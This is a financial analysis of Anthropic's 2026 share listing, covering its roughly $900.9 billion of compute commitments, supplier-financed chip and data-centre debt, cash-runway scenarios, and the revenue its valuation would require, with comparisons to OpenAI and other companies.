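At the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Its chip leases run for five years, but some of its power contracts run for 20. Anthropic will therefore have to keep finding new chips, and customers for them, long after the first chips are out of date.

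A minimum payment is only as reliable as the company that owes it. Amazon could insist on its full $110.0 billion minimum from Anthropic, but it would have good reason to renegotiate if Anthropic got into trouble, because it also holds loans that convert into 1.84 billion Anthropic shares. Those shares were worth about $152.8 billion at the $83 offer price, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

### From $518 billion to $900.9 billion

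The reported total grew by almost three-quarters in six weeks. In late September, before the prospectus was public, PYMNTS reported $518 billion of commitments over the next decade. By 21 October, Parekh was describing a draft with up to $750 billion in commitments, but as much as $150 billion of that was still under negotiation.

The public filing of 26 October left the total blank, so readers added up the parts. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. Mowshowitz arrived at roughly $800 billion, probably by adding the $321.4 billion of leases to the $475 billion, which gives $796 billion.

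Anthropic published its own total for its spending commitments on 2 November and raised it slightly eight days later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) is the source of the earlier breakdown. The total includes contracts signed after the end of September and leases that have not started, which helps explain why it exceeds the earlier estimates.

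| Payment period | 2 November filing | 10 November filing |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months from 30 September 2026 | $69.8 billion | $70.7 billion |
| Whole period to the end of 2030 | $447.5 billion | $451.6 billion |
| After 2030, nearly all by 2045 | $447.9 billion | $449.3 billion |
| Total | $895.4 billion | $900.9 billion |

Half of the money is due in the first four and a quarter years. The rest averages only about $30 billion a year after that, though Anthropic will surely have signed more contracts by then.

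Anthropic could have to pay less or more than the total. About $213.8 billion of the earlier total belonged to contracts that a party can terminate or that depend on a condition, such as the supplier finding finance. For example, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), $34.9 billion of a deal with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure the lease on its building. The total also leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount.

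### Contracted revenue and available cash

Anthropic has committed to pay its suppliers far more than its customers have committed to pay it. At the end of September, it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue yet to be recorded, known as remaining performance obligations. Even if all of that arrived over the next year, it would cover only about a fifth of the payments due in that time.

Contracted revenue, which excludes most usage charges, grew by 28% in the third quarter, from $10.8 billion, while recorded revenue grew by 47%. So Anthropic's attempt to move large customers onto contracts with minimum spending had not yet raised contracted revenue relative to recorded revenue.

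Cash is Anthropic's main protection. Before the share sale it had $146.6 billion in liquidity, or money it could get quickly. Mowshowitz had counted $131 billion on hand from the October filing, whose accounts ended in June. Operations brought in only $2.7 billion during the third quarter, so the $146.6 billion probably includes unused credit or new investment. The share sale added $117.6 billion, bringing liquidity to about $264 billion before fees, almost four times what the company owes over the first year.

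### How long would the cash last?

Spending $451.6 billion over four and a quarter years averages $106 billion a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic had $1.72 of revenue for every dollar of compute expense. At that ratio, $106 billion of annual compute expense would correspond to about $183 billion of annual revenue. (The 2 November figures give $105 billion and $181 billion.) Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue was $67.8 billion, so to maintain that ratio, its average annual revenue through 2030 would have to be 2.7 times as high. Growth of about 50% a year would be enough, and revenue was recently growing more than twice as fast.

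This calculation assumes that every contract goes ahead, that Anthropic buys no other compute, that payments become expenses in the same period, and that other costs grow in proportion to revenue. The $183 billion is the revenue that would keep Anthropic's finances in the same proportions as in the third quarter, when it made a small operating loss. It is not the minimum the company needs to survive.

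To find out when the cash would run short, suppose growth slows sharply. Anthropic pays $70.7 billion for compute in the first year and then $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. Its other cash costs stay at the third quarter's level, about $18.5 billion a year. The change in cash each year is then

revenue − $18.5 billion − compute payments

In Cape Fear Advisors' slow-growth case, revenue over the next four quarters totals $81.7 billion. The quarterly growth rate keeps shrinking by about two-thirds each quarter, as it did between the second and third quarters, and revenue levels off at about $84 billion a year. The other two cases assume that revenue stays at the third quarter's level or immediately falls to half that level.

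| Revenue path | With the share sale | Without the share sale |
|---|---|---|
| Levels off at about $84 billion a year | $87 billion left at the end of 2030 | Cash runs out in mid-2030 |
| Stays at $67.8 billion a year | $22 billion left at the end of 2030 | Cash runs out in August 2029 |
| Falls to $33.9 billion a year | Cash runs out in October 2029 | Cash runs out in August 2028 |

After the share sale, Anthropic could stop growing and still pay for everything it has signed until 2031. In the first year of the slow path, it would use up less than $8 billion. This fits Amodei's account of planning for slow growth. The plan looks less cautious from late 2027, when compute payments rise well above what Anthropic's revenue would be without growth.

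Including some of the missing items would leave less cash. If $100 billion of the payments that Anthropic leaves out of its total fell due before 2031, even the slow path would use up all the cash by then. The first year's bill may also be too low. In Cape Fear Advisors' breakdown of the November figures, longer-term suppliers and conditional contracts account for about $50 billion of the $69.8 billion. The remaining $20 billion or so is roughly what SpaceX would receive if both agreements ended as early as possible. If Anthropic counted them this way, keeping the capacity until September 2027 would cost at least another $12 billion.

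The test also leaves out interest on Anthropic's cash, new loans, and the chance that some of the conditional contracts never start, all of which would help the company.

The result is less reassuring for shareholders than for suppliers. A company that survived to 2031 on the slow path would have spent $177 billion of its investors' money to do so and stopped growing, so nobody would pay $2.1 trillion for it.

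### OpenAI's $1.4 trillion

OpenAI hasn't published a schedule of its contracts, so its current commitments are hard to establish. In November 2025 Sam Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030.

The two figures cover different periods, so the smaller one does not necessarily mean that OpenAI cut its plans by more than half. If OpenAI's spending started at $76 billion in the first year and grew by 23% a year, it would total about $600 billion after five years and $1.4 trillion after eight. The February figure could describe much the same plan, counted only through 2030. It could also reflect smaller ambitions or a stricter definition of "commitments", which can mean anything from a binding minimum to an announced intention. The figure is ten months old,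 and OpenAI may have signed or dropped contracts since.

On either figure, OpenAI's revenue is further from covering its spending than Anthropic's. Spending $600 billion over five years averages $120 billion a year, more than twice OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion in September. Anthropic's average of $106 billion a year is about 1.6 times its annualized revenue, and Anthropic has an adjusted operating profit. At the rate of OpenAI's adjusted losses in the third quarter, the $122 billion it raised in March would cover less than three years of losses, even if every investor paid in full. OpenAI therefore depends much more on further funding than Anthropic does, and it is struggling to complete a $20 billion round.

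### When suppliers finance their customers

A chip or cloud company can help a customer pay for its products by buying the customer's shares, lending it money or guaranteeing its debts. This is called supplier finance or vendor finance. Carmakers do something similar when they lend buyers the money for a car.

For example, in April 2026 Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, while Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic and could add up to $20 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Amazon therefore invested about 5 cents immediately for each dollar of promised purchases, and could invest up to 20 cents more. Zinner says some of the later money becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic meets targets for compute capacity.

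In a more unusual form of lending, the chip company Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic instead of cash rent for chips (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic put off $1 billion of rent for five years, it would owe $1.56 billion. The notes would give Anthropic more time to pay in a bad year, but at a high price for a company that already has trouble covering its costs.

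### Following $34.5 billion of chip debt

Guarantees let suppliers support far larger sums without providing the cash themselves. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such deal, for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips (TPUs).

1. Anthropic agrees to lease the chips for five years from AI XPV Platform, a company set up for this deal.
2. Investors led by funds of the private-equity firm Apollo commit to lend that company $34.5 billion. They pay it out in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives.
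3. The company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic.
4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for the chips to be sold. It then covers most of what the better-protected lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

The debt comes in three parts, or tranches.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
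|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government debt | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Repaying all the debt over five years at an average interest rate of about 6% would take lease payments of roughly $8.2 billion a year. The A2 lenders charge 2.75 percentage points less interest than the B lenders, which saves up to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Broadcom's support accounts for only part of this saving, because the A2 lenders are also repaid before the B lenders.

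Suppose Anthropic defaulted when all $34.5 billion was outstanding, and the chips sold for $17 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders would receive the $17 billion, Broadcom would pay them the remaining $13 billion they were owed, and the B lenders would lose everything. Anthropic would be most likely to default when demand for AI was weak, and used AI chips would then sell for little. Broadcom would therefore pay the most under the guarantee when its own chip sales were probably falling.

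The buildings are financed in a similar way. Five projects raised about $15.2 billion to build data centres for Fluidstack, which rents them and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. The $3.2 billion of debt for one site, Lake Mariner, carries 7.75% interest, so lenders evidently see considerable risk even with Google's support.

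Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. Its best evidence is that lenders provided much of this money before Anthropic's revenue took off, and that $4.5 billion came without Broadcom's support. But that study dates from August. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that borrowing has since become more expensive and that lenders worry AI companies have taken on too much debt. In October Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial income from outside AI data centres. He isn't a neutral source, because his company competes with many of those borrowers to sell compute. But Anthropic also warned in its November filing that suppliers who can't get finance may deliver late or not at all.

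### Does supplier finance inflate demand?

Critics call these deals circular. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales although no outside customer has bought anything. Its share price may rise on the news, which makes the next investment easier. Investors could mistake these sales for demand from people who use AI.

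The usual reply is that companies and consumers pay real money for the models. Anthropic's third-quarter accounts support this, because customers paid far more than its compute cost. Some of those customers may also be its suppliers, since Google, Amazon and Microsoft buy Anthropic's models for their own use or products. Anthropic doesn't name its five largest customers, but even if all five were suppliers, excluding their 21% of revenue would leave $13.4 billion, more than the $9.9 billion compute bill. Anthropic therefore doesn't depend on suppliers' money to pay for the compute it uses now.

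The charge is stronger against OpenAI. Its third-quarter costs, excluding stock-based pay, were more than twice its revenue, so investors' money covered over half of those costs. Amazon and Nvidia, which sell it computing capacity or chips, were among the largest investors in its March funding round. Without investments of this kind, OpenAI would probably not have made some of the purchases that these companies record as sales.

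The reply also applies only to capacity that customers already use. Most of Anthropic's $900.9 billion is for capacity not yet in use, and supplier finance lets builders start on it before it has customers. That isn't deceptive if the contracts are public, as many of Anthropic's now are. But if demand disappoints, a supplier that has invested in a developer and guaranteed its debts can lose on its shares, its guarantee and its future sales.

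## Calculating the revenue that a valuation requires

Anthropic could stop growing and still pay its bills until 2031, but an investor who pays $2.1 trillion for the company needs it to do far more than survive. The revenue that would give that investor a normal return is

required revenue = price × (1 + return)^years ÷ earnings multiple ÷ after-tax margin

Multiplying the price by the return gives what the company must be worth when the investor sells. Dividing that value by the earnings multiple, which is the number of dollars buyers will then pay for each dollar of annual profit, gives the annual profit the company must be making. Dividing that profit by the after-tax margin, which is the share of revenue left as profit after tax, gives the annual revenue it needs.

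### A worked example

Suppose an investor buys Anthropic's shares at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, the lower of the two figures for its first day of trading, and wants a return of 10% a year for ten years. Suppose also that buyers in 2036 will pay 25 times earnings, and that the company will have an operating margin of 25% and pay tax at 21%, the US federal rate.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
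| Value in ten years | $1.3 trillion × 1.10^10 | $3.37 trillion |
| Annual profit after tax | $3.37 trillion ÷ 25 | $135 billion |
| After-tax margin | 25% × (1 − 0.21) | 19.75% |
| Required annual revenue | $135 billion ÷ 0.1975 | $683 billion |

That is about equal to Walmart's revenue in its 2025 financial year, and ten times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. To reach it, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by 26% a year for a decade. Amazon's revenue grew almost that fast from a similar starting point, rising 24% a year from $61 billion in 2012 to $514 billion in 2022. But Amazon kept far less than 25 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit.

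Anthropic's required profit of $135 billion is more than Nvidia earns. Nvidia earned $120.1 billion in its last financial year, according to Fortune (2026), and investors valued it at more than $5 trillion. It earned that profit on $215.9 billion of revenue, a margin of 56%. At the same margin, Anthropic would need about $242 billion of revenue.

Using the fully diluted share count raises the required revenue in proportion. At the first day's closing price, that count gives a value of $1.75 trillion and required revenue of $919 billion. At the latest value of about $2.1 trillion, Anthropic needs revenue of $1.10 trillion, which requires growth of 32% a year.

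### How much the assumptions matter

Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Required at $1.3 trillion | Required at $2.1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | $683 billion | $1.10 trillion |
| 12% return instead of 10% | $818 billion | $1.32 trillion |
| 15 times earnings instead of 25 | $1.14 trillion | $1.84 trillion |
| 46% operating margin, like Microsoft's | $371 billion | $600 billion |
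| Five years instead of ten | $424 billion | $685 billion |
| Fifteen years instead of ten | $1.10 trillion | $1.78 trillion |

The shorter period lowers the required revenue, but Anthropic would have half as long to reach it. Its revenue would have to grow 44% a year to rise from $67.8 billion to $424 billion in five years, compared with 26% a year in the original example.

A 10% return is fairly modest for a company this risky. US government bonds were paying about 5% in late October, so the investor would earn only about five percentage points more for taking the risk. An investor could reasonably require 12%.

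The earnings multiple is the assumption that most needs defending. If a company pays out all its profit, and the profit grows at a rate *g* for ever, a buyer who wants a return *r* should pay

1 / (*r* − *g*)

times next year's profit. At a return of 10%, a multiple of 25 requires growth of 6% a year for ever, which would probably be faster than the economy as a whole. A multiple of 15 requires growth of about 3.3%. Buyers in 2036 may accept a lower return from a company that has by then become large and safe, and at a return of 8%, growth of 4% is enough to justify 25. But companies usually have to reinvest some of their profit to grow at all, which lowers the multiple again. So 25 is a rather generous figure for a company whose fastest growth is over.

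Analysts who seem to disagree about Anthropic's prospects may differ mainly on the multiple of earnings at which they value it. In his August slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), Aswath Damodaran estimates that a $2 trillion price requires close to $1.2 trillion of revenue in ten years, with an after-tax margin of 30% and a 10% cost of capital (the return that investors and lenders require). That implies a multiple of about 14. With the same margin and cost of capital, a multiple of 25 would require only $692 billion. Chan Ahn, quoted by Webull, used a multiple of 25 and arrived at roughly $725 billion by 2036 for the same price, or $950 billion if investors want 13% a year.

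### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that today's shares will still make up the whole company in ten years, but Anthropic will go on giving shares to its staff. If the number of shares grows by 2% a year, each existing share's portion of the company shrinks by 18% over the decade, and the revenue required at a $1.3 trillion valuation rises from $683 billion to $832 billion. This correction applies only if the operating margin leaves out the cost of paying staff in shares, because otherwise that cost is counted twice.

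If Anthropic returned 1% of its value to shareholders every year, its shares would have to gain only about 9% a year, and the required revenue would fall to $623 billion. Large dividends are unlikely soon, however, because Anthropic has $70.7 billion of payments to suppliers due in the year to September 2027.

Investors are also paying for the cash Anthropic already holds. Subtracting its liquidity of about $264 billion from the $1.3 trillion would lower required revenue to $544 billion. But this subtraction would be right only if the business never needed the money, and on the slow-growth path in the previous section, Anthropic uses up two-thirds of it by the end of 2030.

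The formula also treats one outcome as certain. If there is a one-in-five chance that the shares end up worthless, the company would need $854 billion in the other four cases to keep the average at $683 billion.

### The requirement in seats

A standard business seat costs $20 a month, or $240 a year, so earning $683 billion a year would take about 2.8 billion seats. That is more than six times the number of commercial seats Microsoft has for its office software. At $125 a month, the price of a premium seat on monthly billing, it would take 455 million seats, about as many as Microsoft has. At a valuation of $2.1 trillion, Anthropic would need 4.6 billion standard seats, more than the number of people in the world with jobs.

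Seat licences alone therefore can't support the price. If Anthropic sold a standard seat to each of Microsoft's 450 million commercial users, it would earn $108 billion a year, or 16% of the $683 billion. It would also be competing with Microsoft, which has so far sold its own assistant to one in thirty of those users.

According to Armstrong, the top 5% of users on Anthropic's enterprise plan each spend about $1,500 a month. At that rate, only 38 million people would produce $683 billion a year. An investor in Anthropic is mostly betting that tens of millions of jobs will involve that much use of AI, or that software running unattended will generate similar revenue. Computing for such heavy use is expensive, though, so a 25% operating margin is a less safe assumption than it would be for light users.

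### Damodaran's $1.48 trillion

The formula works back from a price to revenue, while a full valuation uses a forecast to estimate the price. Damodaran published a full valuation of Anthropic on 28 October, two days after the company's prospectus, and put its value at $1.48 trillion. With 18 billion shares, that is about $82 per share, a dollar below the price at which Anthropic later sold shares.

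Damodaran estimates Anthropic's revenue by multiplying the size of the market for AI products and services by Anthropic's share of it. His estimate for 2036 is close to $1 trillion, with a best case of $1.5 trillion and a worst case of $200 billion, according to 金融界's report on the valuation. A third of a $3 trillion market would produce $1 trillion, as would a fifth of a $5 trillion market. The $5 trillion market would fit the August slides, which estimate that AI product companies together need $5 trillion of revenue in ten years to justify a combined price of $5 trillion.

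The other inputs are an operating margin of 27.5%, a cost of capital of 9.74% and a sales-to-capital ratio of 3 to 1. At that ratio, Anthropic has to invest $1 for every $3 of extra annual revenue, so growing from $68 billion to $1 trillion would take about $311 billion of investment over the decade.

That may be too little, because the leases that Anthropic had signed but not started by the end of June alone came to $321.4 billion. The comparison is rough, since lease payments include interest and some of the contracts run well past 2036. But if Anthropic leases more of its equipment and rents less computing as a service, more of its spending will count as capital, and it will find it harder to make three dollars of sales for each dollar invested.

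Damodaran sees a risk that Anthropic could fail, citing a bond rating of BB+, one step below the grades that lenders consider safe, and the possibility that companies will cut spending on AI agents in a recession. Anthropic's large cash balance and access to the stock market reduce this risk. A valuation can account for the risk by multiplying the company's value if it survives by the probability that it survives, so a 10% chance of shareholders losing everything lowers the value by 10%.

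These inputs imply a multiple of about 17 times after-tax profit. Revenue of $1 trillion at a 27.5% margin leaves $217 billion after tax at 21%, and $1.48 trillion growing at 9.74% a year becomes $3.75 trillion in ten years. Damodaran therefore forecasts far more revenue than the $683 billion in the worked example, but reaches a roughly similar price because his inputs place a lower value on each dollar of profit in 2036.

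If everything except revenue stayed the same, Anthropic would be worth about $0.3 trillion in Damodaran's worst case and about $2.2 trillion in the best case. This scaling is rough, since a company that sold far less than planned would probably have a lower margin too. Still, the current price of $2.1 trillion is very near the top of the range. Anthropic would need about $1.4 trillion of revenue in 2036 to justify that price on these assumptions.

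Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, is more optimistic. Khan values the shares at $92, or about $1.7 trillion in total, with a bull case of $188 (Mawson 2026, *Anthropic lists with a bang, then market blinks*). Against the $92 valuation, the shares looked cheap at the offer price of $83, but at $114.44 they are 24% too expensive.

### PitchBook's requirement for 2030

PitchBook's June report worked back from the $965 billion valuation of Anthropic's May funding round to the free cash flow the company would need in 2030. It assumed that investors want a 12% annual return and that cash flow grows by only 3% a year after 2030. Each dollar of free cash flow in 2030 would then add 1 ÷ (0.12 − 0.03), or about $11, to the company's value that year. If Anthropic produces $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030, it would be worth $1.5 trillion then. Discounting that by 12% a year for four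 years gives about $953 billion, close to the valuation in May.

PitchBook put the required cash flow at $120 billion to $135 billion. It expected a mature Anthropic to keep 30% to 35% of its revenue as free cash flow, so the company would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion.

| PitchBook's scenario | Revenue in 2030 | Free cash flow margin | Value of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | $150–200 billion | 15–20% | $180–290 billion |
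| Base | $250–350 billion | 30–35% | $550–875 billion |
| Needed for the May price | $345–450 billion | 30–35% | $965 billion |
| Bull | $400–500 billion | 40–45% | $1.15–1.65 trillion |

Even in June, the price was higher than PitchBook's base case supported. The current price of $2.1 trillion is above its bull case. By the same method, justifying that price would require roughly $750 billion to $980 billion of revenue by 2030.

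Anthropic's results since June have been mixed on the points PitchBook told investors to watch. PitchBook's base case requires a gross margin of 40% to 50%, which it estimated by subtracting all computing costs from revenue. Anthropic's margin on that measure was better than expected in the second quarter, at 52%, but fell to 42% in the third. Its run rate comfortably exceeded the $65 billion that PitchBook wanted to see by the time of the listing.

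PitchBook acknowledges that the method is deliberately strict, because it treats 2030 as the end of fast growth. A company whose sales were still rising by 30% a year then would be worth much more than 11 times its cash flow. An investor who pays $2.1 trillion is therefore relying heavily on growth in the 2030s.

### The forecast for 2028

Anthropic was projecting revenue of roughly $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, two people familiar with its finances told Reuters in August. Bankers and investors were using that projection to value the company, according to *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* (Wang, 2026). They were looking two years ahead because current profits are a poor guide to a business growing so fast and spending so much.

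The forecast looks more plausible now than it did in August. Anthropic's run rate was $80 billion at the end of October, and it would have to grow by about 4.6% a month to reach $195 billion in the middle of 2028. It was recently growing by 7% a month. Cape Fear Advisors calculated eight growth rates from the prospectus, and at even the slowest, revenue would reach $193 billion next year, a year ahead of the forecast. But if growth keeps slowing as sharply as it did in the third quarter, next year's revenue will be only about $82 billion. In ION Analytics' downside case, which it doesn't consider the most likely, the market is too small for Anthropic to reach $200 billion in 2028.

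If Anthropic meets the 2028 revenue forecast of $195 billion, its revenue would then have to grow by 33% a year to reach PitchBook's figure of $345 billion in 2030. To reach the $1.10 trillion that the current price requires in 2036, revenue would have to grow by 24% a year for the eight years after 2028.

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, offers a simple calculator that multiplies readers' estimates of Anthropic's revenue in 2028, its profit margin and the multiple of profit that investors will pay. The result can be compared with the $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion valuation that bankers reportedly had in mind. With revenue of $200 billion and a net margin of 25%, Anthropic would make $50 billion in profit. The company would then be worth $1.5 trillion at a multiple of 30 and $2 trillion at a multiple of 40.

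The calculator is useful because anyone can try their own numbers, but it is easy to choose numbers that are too generous. Anthropic made a small operating loss in the third quarter, and if its net margin in 2028 is 15%, the earnings multiple has to be 67 to reach $2 trillion. The result is also a value in 2028, so an investor who wants a return of 10% a year until then should pay only $1.65 trillion now for a company that will be worth $2 trillion.

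### Pricing Anthropic like Palantir

The bankers also made comparisons with fast-growing listed companies, using the ratio of enterprise value (the value of a company's shares plus its debt, minus its cash) to revenue. In August, Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, was worth 53 times its expected 2026 revenue. SpaceX and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare were each worth 41.6 times theirs.

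If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue is about $21 billion, its revenue for 2026 will be roughly $54 billion. It would be worth $2.3 trillion at the same multiple of revenue as SpaceX and Cloudflare, and $2.9 trillion at Palantir's. Its actual enterprise value, which excludes its cash, is about $1.84 trillion, or 34 times revenue. Anthropic looks cheap by comparison, especially since it is growing faster than Palantir.

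In the spring, the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz made a similar argument in *Anthropic grew from $1B to $30B in 15 months*. He compared the three companies on their expected revenue over the next twelve months.

| | Expected growth | Multiple of next year's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 165% | 17 |
| Palantir | 62% | 49 |
| Cloudflare | 29% | 23 |

Tunguz attributes part of Anthropic's discount to its need for capital and to doubt about its future profits. Anthropic might become a high-margin software company or something more like a utility, and a revenue multiple doesn't account for the difference.

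Multiples also change quickly. Cloudflare's rose from 23 in Tunguz's comparison to 41.6 in Reuters' in August. Tunguz used a slightly later twelve months of revenue, but that explains only a small part of the difference for a company growing at 29% a year. On 5 November the Nasdaq fell by close to 6% (Damodaran, 2026, *The AI Trade Deconstructed*). A valuation of Anthropic based on other companies' share prices would have fallen with them, although nothing about Anthropic's customers had changed.

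The companies in the comparison may be overpriced themselves. Under the worked example's assumptions, a company valued at 53 times its revenue has to increase that revenue 28-fold in ten years, or by 39% a year. A higher profit margin would lower the required growth, but it would still be remarkable. An investor who pays Palantir's multiple for Anthropic is implicitly accepting a forecast of this kind.

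### Can anyone forecast revenue in 2036?

Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, thinks exercises like these are mostly guesswork. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, accepts valuation models in private equity, where a buyer has a business plan, a date for selling and a maximum price, and can later check the result against the plan. They may also work for an electricity utility. But Anthropic's main product did not exist in its current form a few years ago, and the technological leader in its industry can change within months. Even if the arithmetic is perfect, the answer depends almost entirely on inputs that nobody knows.

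Damodaran's best case for 2036 is seven and a half times his worst, and lowering the multiple from 25 to 15 raises the revenue Anthropic needs by two-thirds.

Phalippou also doubts that Anthropic can keep high margins for decades. According to Stanford figures cited in the post, only 22 points separated the four leading developers in March on Arena, a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers without knowing which is which. A gap of that size is usually taken to mean that people would prefer an answer from the first developer's model to one from the fourth's about 53% of the time. Suppliers of chips and electricity may also take much of the profit. In *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, the economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026) likewise think that Anthropic's spending commitments make a $2 trillion price very hard to justify.

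In *Chasing New Frontiers*, Khan (2026) takes the opposite view of margins. Khan expects businesses to pay extra for the best model, as they have for the best software over the past two decades. Khan also expects Anthropic to earn unusually good returns on its capital for the next ten years, but rates Anthropic's competitive advantage as narrow. That rating is somewhat hard to reconcile with a price that depends on large profits well after 2036.

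Phalippou's valuation of Anthropic at "under $1 billion" can hardly be meant literally, since the company had more than a hundred times that in cash. But his post also makes a serious calculation of the revenue needed to justify a price of $1.4 trillion. At 25 times earnings, that price requires $56 billion of annual profit, which at a net margin of 20% takes $280 billion of revenue. Anthropic would need that revenue today. If it took ten years to get there, the company would still be worth $1.4 trillion and the investor would have earned nothing. For the investor to earn 10% a year over those ten years, revenue would have to reach $726 billion.

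The best reply to Phalippou is that refusing to forecast doesn't free an investor from relying on a forecast. Anyone who buys at $114 will do well or badly depending on what Anthropic earns, whether or not they have thought about it. Turning the formula round shows what they are relying on:

annual return = (future revenue × after-tax margin × earnings multiple ÷ price)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

The table uses a price of $2.1 trillion, with the margin and multiple from the worked example.

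| Revenue in 2036 | Investor's annual return |
|---|---|
| $200 billion | −7.3% |
| $500 billion | 1.6% |
| $1 trillion | 8.9% |
| $1.5 trillion | 13.4% |

Anthropic would need $693 billion of revenue just to match the return on a government bond that pays 5%. Cape Fear Advisors did a similar calculation in October for a price of $2 trillion. It assumed that after next year Anthropic would grow as fast as Alphabet did in its best decade from a comparable size. An investor would then earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year if next year's revenue is $82 billion, or 11.4% to 13.9% if it is $193 billion. Six quarters of accounts are not enough to tell which revenue figure is more likely.

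Phalippou is right that the models can't establish what Anthropic is worth, but they can rule out some reasons for buying. For example, even $500 billion of revenue in 2036, which would be an extraordinary success, would not justify paying $2.1 trillion for the company unless the buyer also expected much higher margins.

### OpenAI and a smaller developer

Under the worked example's assumptions, OpenAI's target valuation of $1.25 trillion requires annual revenue to reach $657 billion in ten years. That is 13 times its September run rate and would take growth of 29% a year. The $852 billion valuation from its last completed round requires $448 billion, or growth of 25% a year.

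This is a slower pace than Anthropic needs at $2.1 trillion, but OpenAI's profit margin has further to rise. Its operating margin was about −135% in the third quarter, and the formula assumes it will reach 25%. OpenAI will also have to sell more shares to cover its losses in the meantime. Three more years of adjusted losses at the third quarter's rate would total about $131 billion. If OpenAI raised all of that at a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money, the new investors would own 9.5% of the company and required revenue would rise to $725 billion.

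Consumers could supply only part of the required revenue. If each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users paid $20 a month, OpenAI would receive $240 billion a year. Advertising at half of Meta's revenue per user would bring in another $28 billion, if paying users tolerated ads. The rest, well over half of the total, would have to come from businesses.

The same calculation works for much smaller companies. Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of about $6.6 billion. It would need about $3.5 billion of annual revenue in ten years, half a per cent of what OpenAI needs. Businesses in one large country could easily spend that much. But Zhipu's revenue in 2024 was about $43 million, so it would have to grow roughly 80-fold. Its share price has also moved a lot since January, so a buyer today would have to use the current price in the calculation.

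## Testing whether customers will pay that much

Anthropic needs about $1.10 trillion of revenue in 2036 to justify its current valuation, and OpenAI needs about $657 billion. The total of $1.76 trillion is roughly twenty times their likely combined revenue in 2026. Consumers could supply some of it, but most would have to come from employers, who already spend on software, IT services and staff.

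### Budgets that could supply the money

The research firm Gartner forecasts that the world will spend $1.46 trillion on software and $1.56 trillion on IT services in 2026 (Gibson, 2026, *IT spend will breach $7trn for the first time in 2027*).

Office wages are harder to add up. The world economy produces about $120 trillion a year, and a little over half of that goes to workers. If a quarter of their pay is for office work, office wages total about $15 trillion. This seems reasonable given US figures. Roughly 48 million Americans work in management, finance, computing, engineering, law and office support, and at an average of about $90,000 each they earn $4.3 trillion.

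The table shows each budget projected to 2036 and how much of it the developers would need. The growth rates are only assumptions.

| Budget | 2026 | Assumed growth | 2036 | Anthropic's share | Both companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | $1.46 trillion | 8% a year | $3.2 trillion | 35% | 56% |
| IT services | $1.56 trillion | 5% a year | $2.5 trillion | 43% | 69% |
| Office wages | $15 trillion | 4% a year | $22 trillion | 5% | 8% |

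No company has ever had a third of the world's software spending. Microsoft took in about $282 billion in its 2025 financial year, including revenue from cloud computing and video games.

Software spending is growing by about 15% a year, much faster than the table assumes. If it grew at that rate for a decade, it would reach $5.7 trillion, and OpenAI and Anthropic would need 31% of it. But AI already accounts for part of this growth. Gartner (2026) put software spending in 2025 at $1.27 trillion, so it is rising by about $193 billion this year. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue is rising by about $71 billion, more than a third as much. To reach $1.76 trillion in revenue, the two companies would have to add an average of $167 billion a year for ten years.

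Many published estimates of "the AI market" mostly measure the developers' costs. In November, Gartner forecast $4 trillion of AI spending in 2027, including $2.4 trillion for infrastructure such as servers. It forecast only $51 billion for generative AI models, an increase of 82%, which implies $28 billion in 2026. Anthropic alone recorded $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so Gartner presumably counts much of what the developers sell under other headings, such as software.

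### Replacing software or replacing work

An employer that pays $50 a month for a contract-review program will pay about $50 a month for an AI product that only replaces that program. If the AI instead does a fifth of the work of an employee who costs $6,000 a month, it is worth up to $1,200 a month. The most an employer would pay for the same model could therefore be 24 times as high if it replaces an employee's work rather than software.

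The developers' possible revenue from office work is

revenue = office wages × share of the work AI does × share of its value that developers charge

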